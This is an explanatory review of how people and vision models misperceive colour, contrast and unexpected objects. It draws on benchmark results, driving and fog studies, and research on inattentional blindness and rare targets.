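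Such scenes are rare outside a laboratory. In *Color constancy in real-world settings*, Gegenfurtner, Weiss and Bloj (2024) note that laboratory estimates of human colour constancy range from 15 to 80 percent. They asked people in a real office, under five kinds of light, to identify the colour of a familiar item that wasn't there, and found that constancy was close to perfect.

### Where human colour vision fails

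An object's surroundings can change its apparent colour even when the light from the object stays the same. *A neural field model for color perception unifying assimilation and contrast* describes how identical stimulation of the cones produces different colour sensations in different settings. In a second experiment, Heidari-Gorji and colleagues placed the lizards on leaves that gave off the same purple light under every illumination. This reduced colour constancy by about 26 points under yellow light in the office, but did not reduce it under blue light, which is closer to purple.

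Colour constancy also needs light that contains enough wavelengths. Low-pressure sodium lamps, once common over roads, emit almost nothing but yellow light. Under them, surfaces differ only in how much yellow they reflect, so nobody can tell from the reflected light whether a car is red or blue. In *Paradoxical impact of memory on color appearance of faces*, twenty people matched the colours of 35 items, including a strawberry and a tomato. Under sodium light, they matched most items to shades from yellow-orange to brown and reported that things looked drained of colour.

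In very dim light the cones stop responding and vision relies on the rods, a single kind of cell that can't distinguish wavelengths. People may still report colours. According to *Vision under mesopic and scotopic illumination*, observers looking at an array of paper samples saw the lighter ones as blue, green or grey and the darker ones as reddish-orange, whatever their daylight colours. A witness who sincerely names the colour of a coat seen in near darkness may be reporting only how light or dark it was.

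Other errors come from the viewer's eyes. Colour-vision deficiency affects about 8 percent of males and 0.5 percent of females, according to *Diagnosing Vision Language Models' Perception by Leveraging Human Methods* (Hayashi, Ozaki and colleagues, 2025). People with protanopia lack the cones for long wavelengths, so reds look very dark to them, and a red tail light may look dim. People with deuteranopia lack the medium-wavelength cones and confuse reds with greens. People with red-green deficiencies may also confuse other colours. In *Perception of color emotions for single colors in red-green defective observers*, most people with normal vision called cyan samples blue, while more than half of those with a red-green deficiency called them green, except for the dark samples. Differences in brightness can help people with these deficiencies, according to *Variability and systematic differences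 in normal, protan, and deutan color naming*. The fixed position of the red lamp in a traffic light can also help.

A photograph can also leave the lighting unclear. In February 2015, internet users disagreed about a badly lit picture of a dress, which some saw correctly as blue and black and others saw as white and gold. The prevailing explanation, according to *Blue-Black or White-Gold?*, is that viewers assume different lighting. Someone who assumes bluish light discounts the blue and sees white and gold, while someone who assumes yellowish light sees blue and black. Hesslinger and Carbon (2016), in *#TheDress*, tested 24 people from each group and found that scrambling the picture, which removed some of the clues to its lighting, reduced the difference between the groups.

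The dress is unusual because people disagree about its colours. *Explaining #theShoe based on the optimal color hypothesis* notes that ordinary colour illusions mislead everyone in the same way. Asking a second person would therefore expose the ambiguity of the dress but would probably not catch an ordinary illusion.

### How well models read colours

The simplest test of how a model names colours is a plain coloured square, with no object or shadow. Gomez-Villa, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2025), in *Color Names in Vision-Language Models*, tested six models this way. For 111 strong, typical colours, the models' names agreed with people's in 83 to 100 percent of cases. For a fuller set of 330, including pale and in-between shades, agreement was 64 to 83 percent. The study compared the names for the fuller set with the predictions of two mathematical models of human colour naming, so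 some of the disagreement may come from errors in those two models.

*ColorBench* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) used more realistic pictures. It tested 32 vision-language models with multiple-choice questions on ten colour tasks, and people did nine of those tasks. An eleventh task tested recolouring. The table compares people with the model that did best on each task.

| Task | People (% correct) | Best model (% correct) |
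|---|---|---|
| Recognise a colour | 92.0 | 82.9 |
| Find the object of a given colour | 90.1 | 89.6 |
| Compare colours | 79.8 | 71.3 |
| Count objects of a given colour | 81.3 | 50.5 |
| Judge colours in an illusion | 63.0 | 50.5 |
| Find a camouflaged object | 83.8 | 77.1 |
| Read a number hidden in coloured dots | 94.0 | 66.8 |

The largest gaps are on tasks that require more than recognising a colour. For example, a model that recognises red perfectly can still miscount the red cars. Most models did better on illusions and camouflage when the researchers removed the colour. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step improved most of its scores but lowered its score on illusions from 50.5 to 44.1 percent. Liang and colleagues found that when a model reasoned for longer, it could focus on the misleading surroundings instead of comparing the two colours. Newer models have replaced the strongest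 ones in the table, so the gaps may be smaller now.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Perceptual Constancy in Large Vision-Language Models*, tested constancy in 155 models, mostly with photographs and videos. Average accuracy was 59 percent for colour, 58 percent for size and 72 percent for shape. Individual models ranged from below 20 percent to above 90 percent, so the averages are a poor guide to any one product. Larger models did better, but model size accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation in colour scores. The paper gives the number of experiments as 236 in one place and 253 in another, which is a reason not to rely on small differences.

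Evidence from newer models is more encouraging. *AppCon-Bench* (Jimenez-Navarro, Serrano and Masia, 2026) tested whether people and 12 open models could recognise the same material in realistic computer-generated images. In the simplest task, the observer saw a reference object and chose which of two others had the same material. When only the lighting changed, the best model, Qwen3.8-27B, was right 80 percent of the time and people 77 percent. When the object's shape changed instead, the model was right 74 percent of the time and people 83 percent. The materials differed in gloss and metallic appearance, so the result doesn't show that the model would recognise the white van's colour under orange light.

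Hayashi and colleagues used Ishihara plates, which hide a number among coloured dots, to test whether models can predict what a person with deficient colour vision would see. On one plate, people with normal vision read 8 and people with red-green deficiencies often read 3. The researchers told six models which type of vision to imitate and asked them for the number.

For normal vision, GPT-4o gave the right answer on 19 of the 21 plates that had one, and the other models scored between 0 and 71 percent. For the two red-green deficiencies, no model exceeded 24 percent, and several mostly repeated their normal-vision answers. Describing the deficiency in the prompt barely helped. These low scores show that the models struggle to predict what people with these deficiencies see, not that the models are colour-blind. An assistant that tells a traveller to follow the green line may therefore be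 unable to anticipate that the traveller can't pick it out.

GPT-4o's accuracy for normal vision also excludes four plates on which a person with normal vision sees no number. GPT-4o answered 74 for all four, which is the number on a different plate in the set. These answers are false alarms, although the prompt encouraged them by asking which number the model saw.

### The usual colour and the visible one

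A model may also report an object's usual colour instead of its colour in the image. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026) tested three models on objects shown in grey. When asked what colour each object was in the image, the models were correct only 15 to 23 percent of the time. Two of the three scored higher when asked for the object's usual colour. The models' knowledge of usual colours may have interfered with their answers about the image, though a general preference for certain answers could also explain the result.

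*Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) reports that most models correctly identified the colours of unnaturally coloured objects about 30 percent of the time. The paper attributes the errors to models detecting the colour but failing to attach it to the right object, or to interference from prior knowledge. People seem less prone to this. *Chromatic adaptation from achromatic stimuli with implied color* reports that familiar objects have only a small effect on human colour constancy.

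Models can sometimes distinguish an object's colour in a picture from its usual colour. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) uses 469 recoloured objects, such as a blue strawberry, and tests models on both colours. Its analysis covers only pictures for which the model gives both colours correctly, so the study can't show how often models fail.

### Naming an object by its colour

A model can misread an object's colour, for example by calling a white van orange. It can also read the colour correctly but rely on it too heavily to identify the object, for example by treating any orange glow as a flame. Correcting the camera's colour balance may fix the first error, but it won't help with the second. For that, the model needs training pictures of orange lights that aren't fires, or another cue such as smoke.

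ColorBench's recolouring test is closer to this second problem. Liang and colleagues took 493 pictures with questions that don't depend on colour, such as how many objects are present. They made nine new versions of each picture by applying three different colour shifts to each of three areas: the whole picture, the object in question and the largest unrelated area. A model got credit only if it answered correctly on the original and all nine new versions.

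The best model, InternVL2.5-78B, passed on 86 percent of the pictures, and GPT-4o passed on 46 percent. GPT-4o's failures include pictures it got wrong in their original colours, so colour did not necessarily change its answer on the other 54 percent. A pass also requires ten correct answers, so a model that ignored colour but made random errors on 5 percent of answers would pass on only about 60 percent of the pictures (0.95 to the power of 10). Step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4o's score to 70 percent, so at least some of its failures did not come from an inability to see the picture.

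Colour can influence judgements other than what an object is. In *Seeing Red, Thinking Bad*, Ide, Yamada and colleagues (2026) showed four open models pictures of short sentences that mixed praise and criticism, and asked whether each sentence was positive, neutral or negative. They coloured either the positive or the negative words, using six colours at three strengths, without changing the wording. They scored the answers as +1, 0 or −1 and compared the average with the average for all-black text.

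| Model | Largest positive shift | Largest negative shift |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | +0.42 | −0.48 |
| IDEFICS2-8B | +0.16 | −0.36 |
| LLaVA-Vicuna-7B | +0.06 | −0.06 |
| LLaVA-Mistral-7B | +0.03 | −0.01 |

Qwen2-VL's largest negative shift came from colouring the negative words red. A shift of −0.48 across 100 sentences is equivalent to 48 answers moving one step, such as from neutral to negative. These shifts are the most extreme from 36 colour conditions, so typical shifts were smaller. With longer sentences that put the praise in one half and the criticism in the other, colour had no effect on Qwen2-VL, whose answers always matched the sentiment of the second half. Colour still affected IDEFICS2's answers on these sentences. All four models are now old. The study tested responses to written words, so it is not evidence that a red light makes a model analysing camera images more likely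 to report danger.

### Brake lights reported as a house fire

Hindustan Times' *Are Those Brake Lights or a House on Fire?* describes a woman in Houston whose Wyze home camera alerted her at work that her neighbour's house was on fire. She played the video and saw the red brake lights of the neighbour's car shining in the dark. The camera's model may well have identified the colour correctly and mistaken only its source. Another owner's camera reported a brown bear in the yard when she was sweeping in brown clothes.

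This story shows that the error happens in a product on sale and that it can recur, since the woman kept getting fire alerts. It can't show how often the error happens. Wyze claims more than 13 million users, and one of its founders describes the alerts as usually accurate, but the article gives no figure for errors. If a million cameras each sent 20 alerts a day and only one alert in 100,000 was absurd, owners would still receive 200 absurd alerts a day. Newspapers are also more likely to hear about false alarms than misses, since a camera that overlooks a real fire sends its owner no alert.

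The story also does not prove that red was the cause. The darkness, the spread of the glow or a reflection in the window might have mattered more. An engineer could check by recolouring the brake lights in the video, as Liang and colleagues did with their pictures, and rerunning the model. If the fire alert disappeared when the lights turned green, the model was relying on their colour. If it remained, the next step would be to vary the brightness and shape of the glow.

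## Errors from low contrast, blur, glare and fog

A white van in front of a white wall keeps its shape and colour but is hard to see, because almost nothing separates it from the wall. It has little contrast, which is the difference in brightness between an object and its surroundings relative to their overall brightness. A common formula is

contrast = (Lmax − Lmin) ÷ (Lmax + Lmin)

where Lmax is the luminance of the lighter area (how much light it sends towards the viewer) and Lmin is the luminance of the darker one. Contrast is 0 when the two areas match and 1 when the darker one sends no light at all. A coat with a luminance of 10 in front of a pavement with a luminance of 90 has a contrast of 0.8.

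Fog lowers contrast because its droplets scatter some of the coat's light away from the driver and scatter daylight towards the driver instead. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *The foggy effect of egocentric distance in a nonverbal paradigm*, simulated this with a simple rule. At distance d, a share e^(−σd) of the scene's own colour remains and grey fog makes up the rest, where σ is the density of the fog. If the fog is as bright as the average of coat and pavement, Lmax + Lmin stays the same while the difference between them shrinks, so

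C(d) = C0 × e^(−σd)

where C0 is the contrast without fog. The table works this out for a density of 0.03 per metre.

| Distance | Own light remaining | Coat | Pavement | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 100% | 10 | 90 | 0.80 |
| 25 m | 47% | 31 | 69 | 0.38 |
| 50 m | 22% | 41 | 59 | 0.18 |
| 100 m | 5% | 48 | 52 | 0.04 |

Meteorologists usually define visibility as the distance at which 5 percent of the light gets through, so this is fog with a visibility of about 100 metres. Brighter fog reduces contrast more. If the fog were as bright as the pavement, the contrast at 50 metres would be 0.11 instead of 0.18.

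### Glare, darkness and motion blur

Glare also adds unwanted light. Some of the light from oncoming headlamps scatters inside the eye or the camera lens and adds a veil of light over everything nearby. Suppose that at night the coat has a luminance of 1 and the road behind it 9, which again gives a contrast of 0.8. A veil of 20 raises these to 21 and 29, reducing the contrast to 0.16. Doubling the street lighting would raise the contrast to only 0.27. *Psychosocial responses to outdoor artificial light at night (ALAN)*, however, lists a finding that under glare the level of road lighting had no effect on what drivers could see.

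Headlamps also cause problems for a camera because its dynamic range, the ratio between the brightest and dimmest light it can record in one frame, is limited. Each sensor cell can hold only so much charge, and any light beyond that limit is recorded as the same white. If the range is 1,000 to 1 and the exposure is short enough to keep the headlamps within the limit, anything less than a thousandth as bright is lost in the noise, which could include a pedestrian beside the car. A longer exposure makes the pedestrian visible but turns the headlamps into a white patch that may spread over her. Some cameras combine a short exposure with a long one, though a moving object can then appear in two places. The eye handles a wider range but needs time to adjust, and full adaptation to darkness takes tens of minutes.

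Darkness makes the camera's readings less reliable even without glare. Photons arrive at random, so if a cell collects N photons on average, its count varies by about √N from one exposure to the next. This variation is 1 percent of the average at 10,000 photons and 10 percent at 100. In the table, the coat and pavement at 100 metres differ by about 8 percent, so a single cell collecting 100 photons could barely register the difference. Averaging neighbouring cells reduces the noise but loses fine detail.

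A longer exposure collects more photons but blurs whatever moves. A cyclist crossing the road at 5 metres per second moves 5 millimetres in a thousandth of a second and 17 centimetres in a thirtieth, which is wider than a leg. Software can't fully restore detail that never reached the sensor, which is one argument for radar or lidar as a back-up.

### The faintest pattern a person can see

How much contrast a person needs depends on how fine the pattern is. Researchers measure this with light and dark stripes, and describe their fineness as the number of light-dark pairs, or cycles, in one degree of the visual field. The contrast sensitivity function gives a person's sensitivity at each fineness, where

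sensitivity = 1 ÷ faintest visible contrast

so someone who can just see stripes with a contrast of 0.01 has a sensitivity of 100.

Cai, Yin and colleagues (2025) state in *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics* that human sensitivity to contrast peaks between 2 and 4 cycles per degree. At thirty metres, 3 cycles per degree means stripes about 9 centimetres wide. Sensitivity falls for finer stripes because of the eye's optics, and for very broad ones because neighbouring cells in the visual system inhibit one another. This inhibition helps people ignore gradual changes in lighting.

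In bright light, contrast sensitivity depends little on the amount of light. In dim light, it is proportional to the square root of the light reaching the retina, so a pattern needs ten times the contrast to be visible in a hundredth of the light. The pedestrian at 100 metres in fog has a contrast of 0.04, so a driver can see only the details for which their sensitivity is at least 25. By day, the driver may see the rough outline of a body but no face or hands, and at night may see nothing.

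Viewing time also matters, because people pick up coarse patterns better than fine detail in a brief glance. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) uses this to explain why blurring a model's test images makes its behaviour more human. The people in the comparison saw each picture for 200 milliseconds. The best-matching blur keeps about 82 percent of the contrast of stripes at 3 cycles per degree and 11 percent at 10, which roughly matches human sensitivity at that duration. It raised the model's error consistency with people from 0.28 to 0.37. Error consistency measures how far two observers err on the same images beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. More blur also steadily raised the model's shape bias, as expected if surface texture is mostly fine detail.

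### Contrast sensitivity in models

Cai and colleagues tested the image encoders of 45 models, mostly foundation models, which are large models that engineers adapt to many tasks. Because an encoder outputs only features, the researchers had no direct measure of whether it detected a pattern. They instead gave it a plain grey image and one with a faint striped patch, and measured the angle between the two lists of features. An angle of zero means that the encoder's output is the same for both images. In a human-like encoder, the angle would stay the same along the curve of the faintest contrasts people can see and grow as contrast rose above it. The researchers scored how closely each encoder matched this pattern with a rank correlation, for which 1 is a perfect match.

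None of the encoders followed the human curve, although DINOv2 responded less to very coarse and very fine stripes, as people do. OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, responded erratically. For grey stripes, the scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.59, and a baseline with no encoder scored 0.47, higher than most of the encoders. Every model's sensitivity fell faster in dim light than a person's does. Cai and colleagues suggest that this may be because training photographs are mostly well exposed and contain little information in their dark areas.

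The models came closer to people on masking, in which one pattern makes a similar pattern on top of it harder to see, as when railings obscure the outline of a thin person standing in front of them. The best DINOv2 versions scored 0.95 and 0.98 on the two masking tests, compared with 0.51 and 0.67 without an encoder. Cai and colleagues think models learn masking because ordinary photographs are full of overlapping patterns, whereas faint patterns on plain backgrounds, such as a pedestrian in fog, are rare.

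DINOv2 and OpenCLIP also showed some contrast constancy, meaning that clearly visible stripes kept much the same apparent contrast however fine they were. In people, this keeps an object's contrast looking steady as the object moves away. The evidence for the models is limited, because only one encoder had a smaller error than the baseline with no encoder.

The researchers had to modify the models to accept fractional pixel values for the tests, because the steps between the 256 brightness levels of an ordinary image are often larger than the faintest contrast people can see. A product that works with ordinary images may therefore lose a faint pattern before the image reaches its model.

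Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, could simply ask, because their eight open models answer in words. They showed each model patches of visual noise at different levels of fineness and contrast and asked questions such as "Is there a pattern on the image?" For each fineness, they plotted the share of "yes" answers against contrast c and fitted the curve

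P(c) = 1 − e^(−(c/α)^β)

where α sets the position of the curve and β its steepness. The contrast at which P reaches 50 percent counts as the faintest visible one. With α = 0.1 and β = 2, that contrast is 0.083 and the sensitivity is 12.

The shapes of the models' sensitivity curves had correlations with the human curve of between 0.31 and 0.86. Both extremes came from the Qwen2.5-VL family, with the smaller model at 0.86 and the larger at 0.31, so a larger model was not necessarily a closer match. A similarly shaped curve also did not mean a similar level of sensitivity. The smaller Qwen model was among the furthest from people in level, while LLaVA-1.5, the closest in level, had a correlation of only 0.54. The models were less sensitive than people mainly to coarse patterns, and some were more sensitive than people to fine ones.

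The researchers also worded the question in 25 ways, using words such as "design", "motif" or "noticeable". Answers from the InternVL2.5 models varied a great deal with the wording, while those from LLaVA-1.5 were more stable. Some of this variation may be unrelated to vision, since "Is there a composition on the image?" and "Is there a pattern on the image?" are different questions. The fitted curve also starts at zero, so it cannot account for a model that answers "yes" to a blank image. A model that tends to answer "yes" would therefore look more sensitive than it is.

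In the two InternVL3 models for which Hernández-Cámara and colleagues present results, classification accuracy fell most when they removed detail, or added noise, at the level of fineness to which the model was most sensitive. An engineer who knows how sensitive a model is to coarse and fine detail can therefore guess which kinds of blur or noise will harm it most.

Some of a model's answers may hardly depend on the picture. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) proposes testing this by blurring the part of the picture that a question is about and measuring how much the model's next-word probabilities change. If a model's confidence that a crossing is empty stays the same after the crossing is blurred beyond recognition, the model isn't using the crossing to answer.

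### When models beat people on distorted images

For several years the standard test of accuracy on poor images was ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019. It adds noise, blur, weather effects and digital damage to ImageNet photographs. Models trained only on clean photographs did badly on it, and people did far better than models on distorted images generally. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue that the test has become much less informative, because newer models train on huge collections of web images that already contain blur, noise and bad weather. Training on foggy images helps a product that has to work in fog, but a high score may show only that the model was trained on that kind of distortion.

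Li and colleagues therefore built LAION-C from six distortions that are unlikely to appear on the web, each at five strengths:

- Mosaic replaces each tile of the picture with another photograph of similar average colour.
- Vertical lines redraws the picture in short, bent strokes.
- Glitched shifts blocks of the picture sideways and separates its colour channels.
- Checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate squares.
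- Shapes covers the picture with circles, stars and squares.
- Stickers covers it with small pieces of other photographs.

They tested 58 models and 19 people, who classified 11,400 images between them. People saw each image for 2.5 seconds, then had 2 seconds to choose one of 16 categories. They earned a small bonus for high accuracy. The table gives the percentage correct, averaged over the five strengths. EVA-G is the transformer with the highest overall score.

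| Distortion | Average person | Best person | EVA-G | GPT-4o | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8 | 58.0 | 48.8 | 42.8 | 28.0 |
| Vertical lines | 43.6 | 55.3 | 53.6 | 45.4 | 18.8 |
| Glitched | 71.0 | 78.7 | 70.8 | 65.1 | 20.8 |
| Checkerboard | 53.1 | 63.4 | 97.2 | 80.1 | 23.4 |
| Shapes | 34.3 | 40.4 | 81.0 | 54.2 | 21.2 |
| Stickers | 29.1 | 35.7 | 53.4 | 36.5 | 7.0 |
| **All six** | **47.0** | **55.2** | **67.5** | **54.1** | **19.9** |

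EVA-G's overall lead comes entirely from the checkerboard, shapes and stickers. The best people scored higher than EVA-G on the other three distortions, though a related model, EVA02, scored higher than they did on vertical lines. Each person saw only two of the six distortions, so the "best person" column combines different people. ResNet-50 scored below the average person on every distortion.

Stickers hide between 66 and 92 percent of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that models get their large leads by using the background that remains visible. Relying on background would work badly for detecting a pedestrian on a motorway, as it did for the networks that mislabelled objects in unfamiliar settings.

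Training on the exact distortions raised one transformer's average from 57 to 88 percent, so the images contained far more usable information than either it or the people had extracted. None of the six distortions is fog, glare or motion blur, and a classifier that has to choose one of 16 categories has no way to indicate that nothing is recognizable. LAION-C shows that the best models can cope with strange images, but it doesn't show how a car's detector will perform in fog or low sun, conditions that have led US regulators to investigate Tesla's driver-assistance software.

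### Drivers in fog and at night

In 1999, thick fog came down on a Canadian motorway and 87 vehicles piled up. Culham (2012), in *New ideas on how drivers perceive speed emerge from the fog*, cites statistics suggesting that fog doubles the risk of an accident. The paper describes a widely accepted explanation, that drivers in fog underestimate their speed and so drive too fast. The laboratory evidence for this came from scenes with contrast reduced equally at all distances, whereas real fog hides distant things and leaves the nearby road fairly clear.

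In *Foggy perception slows us down*, Pretto, Bresciani and colleagues (2012) compared the two kinds of contrast loss in a driving simulator, keeping the scene's overall contrast the same for both. Twelve drivers judged which of two scenes was moving faster, and ten others tried to drive at set speeds with the speedometer hidden.

| Visibility | Speed that looked like 65 km/h in clear air | Speed driven |
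|---|---|---|
| Clear | 65.0 km/h | 85.1 km/h |
| Moderate fog | 54.7 km/h | 77.3 km/h |
| Severe fog | 41.7 km/h | 70.9 km/h |
| Moderate even loss | 95.5 km/h | 93.6 km/h |
| Severe even loss | 95.2 km/h | 101.3 km/h |

In severe fog, a scene moving at 42 km/h looked as fast as a clear scene moving at 65 km/h, and drivers slowed down. When contrast fell evenly across the view, as it does through a dirty or misted windscreen, drivers sped up. Pretto and colleagues think perceived speed depends on whether the centre or the edge of the view is clearer. To test this, they created an "anti-fog" that hides nearby things and leaves distant ones clear. Drivers averaged 104 km/h in anti-fog, 68 in clear air and 53 in ordinary fog.

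The differences between conditions are more reliable than the speeds themselves. In the first driving test, the target speeds averaged 63 km/h, and drivers far exceeded them even in clear air. The simulated road also had no trees, signs or other cars. Findings on low contrast in general are less consistent. *Estimating time-to-contact when vision is impaired* describes one simulator study in which low contrast made speeds harder to tell apart and another in which it didn't, although speed judgements became less accurate in both.

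If fog makes drivers slow down, misjudged distance may explain pile-ups better than misjudged speed does. Dong and colleagues cite fog-chamber experiments in which people overestimated the distance to the vehicle ahead by 20 to 30 percent by day and by up to 55 to 60 percent at night, compared with clear air. A driver who wants a 50-metre gap but overestimates distance by 25 percent will leave only 40 metres.

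People in those experiments stated distances aloud, which they tend to do badly. Dong and colleagues instead had twenty people in virtual reality look at a ball in fog, turn round and place a basketball at the same distance in clear air. The denser the fog, the further away they placed the basketball. But beyond about 15 metres they generally placed it too near, possibly because of the virtual setting, so the experiment is better evidence that fog makes things look further away than of how much further.

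Darkness creates a different kind of overconfidence. *Blind haste* links falling light with more speeding and describes an explanation in which the vision used for steering still works at low contrast, but the vision used for recognising objects gets much worse. A driver who can follow the road easily has little reason to suspect that an unlit pedestrian would be invisible.

In experiments by Graf and Krebs, described in *Mobile Eye Tracking During Real-World Night Driving*, drivers who had not been warned detected roadside objects, such as a small carton and a model pedestrian, earlier by day than at night. High beams gave them only a slight advantage over low beams. Detection distances varied widely between drivers, perhaps partly because of differences in eyesight. According to *Lighting a Path for Autonomous Vehicle Communication*, catastrophic pedestrian crashes outside car parks are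 three to four times more likely in the dark than in daylight. Tiredness and alcohol are also more common at night, so poor visibility probably accounts for only part of that difference.

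## Errors from attention and expectation

People can miss things that are large, sharp and well lit, because they may be attending to something else or may have learned not to expect them. Expectation can also lead people to misidentify an object they saw too briefly.

### Inattentional blindness

In *Gorillas in our midst*, Simons and Chabris (1999) had viewers of a short film count the passes made by three basketball players in white shirts. About half a minute in, a woman dressed as a gorilla appeared, beat her chest in front of the camera and left. Half the audience did not notice her, including some people who had looked directly at her, as Simons recalls in *But Did You See the Gorilla?*. Psychologists call this failure to notice inattentional blindness.

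*Gorillas in our midst* reported that the chance of noticing an unexpected object depended on how similar it was to the other objects and how hard the counting was. The chance did not seem to depend on how close the object came to the places people were watching. A driver concentrating on the car in front could therefore miss a cyclist right beside it. In 2010, Simons made a second film for viewers who already knew about the gorilla. They watched for it and missed other unexpected events.

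People who miss the gorilla may still have some awareness of it. *Did you perceive the invisible gorilla after all?* (Young, 2024) describes newer evidence of this in people who did not knowingly see an object, though such awareness is little help to a driver who has to brake for the object.

Training doesn't prevent the effect. Drew, Võ and Wolfe, in *The invisible gorilla strikes again* (2013), asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for nodules, small lumps that can be cancerous. The last case also contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of the average nodule. According to Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, 20 of the 24 radiologists (83 percent) did not report the gorilla, although many had looked directly at it.

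A gorilla is not a medical finding, so the experiment can't show how often radiologists miss a disease they weren't looking for. Evidence on that is limited. The review *Inattentional blindness in medicine* found only five papers that tested the effect in radiology, and only some of them used findings that mattered to the patient, such as a large breast mass. Shin cites one case in which 11 of 12 ophthalmologists missed signs of iron poisoning after being asked to rule out melanoma.

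In *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, Robson and Tangen (2023) hid a gorilla in a fingerprint and found that professional analysts were more likely than novices to miss it when it was large. They attribute this to experts filtering out what is irrelevant to the match. Such filtering may be part of doing the job well, but it becomes dangerous when something that seemed irrelevant turns out to matter.

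*The Dynamic and Fragile Nature of Eyewitness Memory Formation* describes a study by Pammer and colleagues in which people looked for 1.5 seconds at a photograph taken from inside a car and judged whether it was safe to drive there. Ten percent did not report a child running towards the road, and more than half did not report an adult or child standing close to it. These people were looking for hazards, unlike the viewers who were counting passes. But they saw a still photograph only once, while a real driver can look again and is helped by movement.

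### Drivers who look at a motorcycle and pull out

Some drivers stop at a junction, look towards an approaching motorcycle and pull out in front of it. Road-safety researchers call the resulting crashes "looked but failed to see" crashes. *The illusion of absence* notes that drivers often say afterwards that the other vehicle came out of nowhere, though a driver who faces blame has a reason to say so whether or not it is true.

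Experiments suggest that at least some of them are telling the truth. In *The ‘Saw but Forgot’ error*, drivers at a simulated junction were sometimes completely unable to report one of the oncoming vehicles, and in 70 percent of those cases it was a motorcycle. As the title suggests, a driver may see the motorcycle but forget it before deciding to go. The first experiment recorded failed reports but not whether the drivers would have pulled out, so it did not measure simulated crashes.

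Another explanation is that drivers look too briefly. *Drivers’ Visual Search Behavior Toward Vulnerable Road Users at Junctions* describes an earlier study in which people watched videos of a car stopping at a junction and pressed a button when they thought it was safe to go. Experienced drivers looked at motorcycles for much less time than novices did, and for less time than drivers who also rode motorcycles. The researchers proposed that experienced drivers, who rarely meet a motorcycle, look away before they realise what they are looking at. But a short glance could also mean that the driver recognised the motorcycle quickly, so the length of a glance alone doesn't show whether recognition failed. The study does show that years of driving a car don't teach the same habits as riding a motorcycle.

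### Rare targets

Airport screeners and radiologists search for targets that are rarely present. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports that breast cancer screening in North America finds three or four cancers for every 1,000 women. In a 2005 study, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner cut the share of images containing a target from 50 percent to 1 percent, and the miss rate rose from 7 to 30 percent, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

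Part of this rise could be a sensible response to the odds. Suppose each bag gives a screener an impression of danger that can be expressed as a number. Harmless bags average 0 and bags with a weapon average *d*, both with a standard deviation of 1. If a share *p* of bags contain a weapon, the screener makes the fewest errors by reporting every bag above the threshold

t = d/2 + ln((1 − p)/p) ÷ d

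With *d* = 3, this puts the threshold at 1.5 when half the bags contain a weapon and at 3.03 when one in a hundred does. The table applies both thresholds to 1,000 bags, ten of which contain a weapon.

| Threshold | Share of weapons missed | Weapons missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 7% | 0.7 | 66 |
| 3.03 | 51% | 5.1 | 1.2 |

The higher threshold cuts total errors from about 67 to about 6, but the screener now misses half the weapons. Someone who tries only to make as few errors as possible will therefore miss rare targets. The formula treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, but for an airport a miss is worse. If missing a weapon is 99 times as bad as searching a harmless bag, the best threshold goes back to 1.5.

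People may also miss rare targets for reasons unrelated to the odds. For moving displays, *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* rejects one proposed reason, that people stop searching too soon. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, studied 60 people searching for targets that appeared 10 or 50 percent of the time and attributed most of the misses to mind wandering. These causes call for different remedies, because changing the reward for a correct answer won't help someone whose attention has drifted.

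Trained professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found this effect in radiologists and airport screeners, and others in which drivers noticed fewer hazards when hazards became rare. It is harder to tell how much rarity raises professionals' miss rates at work. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports miss rates as high as 30 percent for radiologists and 95 percent for baggage screeners, but some tumours are faint and smugglers hide their weapons, so professionals would miss some targets even if targets were common.

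The effect is also hard to reduce. The same paper describes seven changes that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including slower responses and searching in pairs. People found more of the rare targets only when the researchers inserted bursts of trials in which targets were common and people were told whether they were right. This change also increased false alarms, as the formula predicts for a lower threshold.

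### A tool mistaken for a gun

Expectation can also change what people call an object they have seen. Payne developed the Weapons Identification Task in 2001, and *The Weapons Identification Task* (Rivers, 2017) describes it in detail. A photograph of a Black or white man's face appears for a fifth of a second, followed by a picture of a gun or a tool for another fifth of a second, and then visual noise. The participant then presses a key for "gun" or "tool".

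In Payne's first experiment, 31 participants with no strict deadline identified guns faster after a Black face than after a white one. In the second, 32 participants who had to answer quickly mistook tools for guns more often after a Black face.

Rivers repeated both experiments with new pictures and 82 usable participants. The table gives the percentage of errors.

| Deadline | Tool called a gun, after Black face | Tool called a gun, after white face | Gun called a tool, after Black face | Gun called a tool, after white face |
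|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 46.8 | 38.5 | 25.4 | 32.9 |
| 1 second | 18.7 | 15.3 | 14.8 | 15.3 |

When people had half a second to answer, the face shifted their errors by about eight percentage points in each direction. With a full second, they made fewer than half as many errors overall and the differences shrank. At the shorter deadline, people were close to guessing when they saw a tool, so the high error rates reflect the time limit and don't show how often people make this mistake in everyday life.

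The effect looks real. Rivers also analysed the published experiments and found no sign that selective publication had produced the effect, though selective publication could have made it look larger. The replication was not preregistered (Rivers did not publish the analysis plan in advance), and the participants were students.

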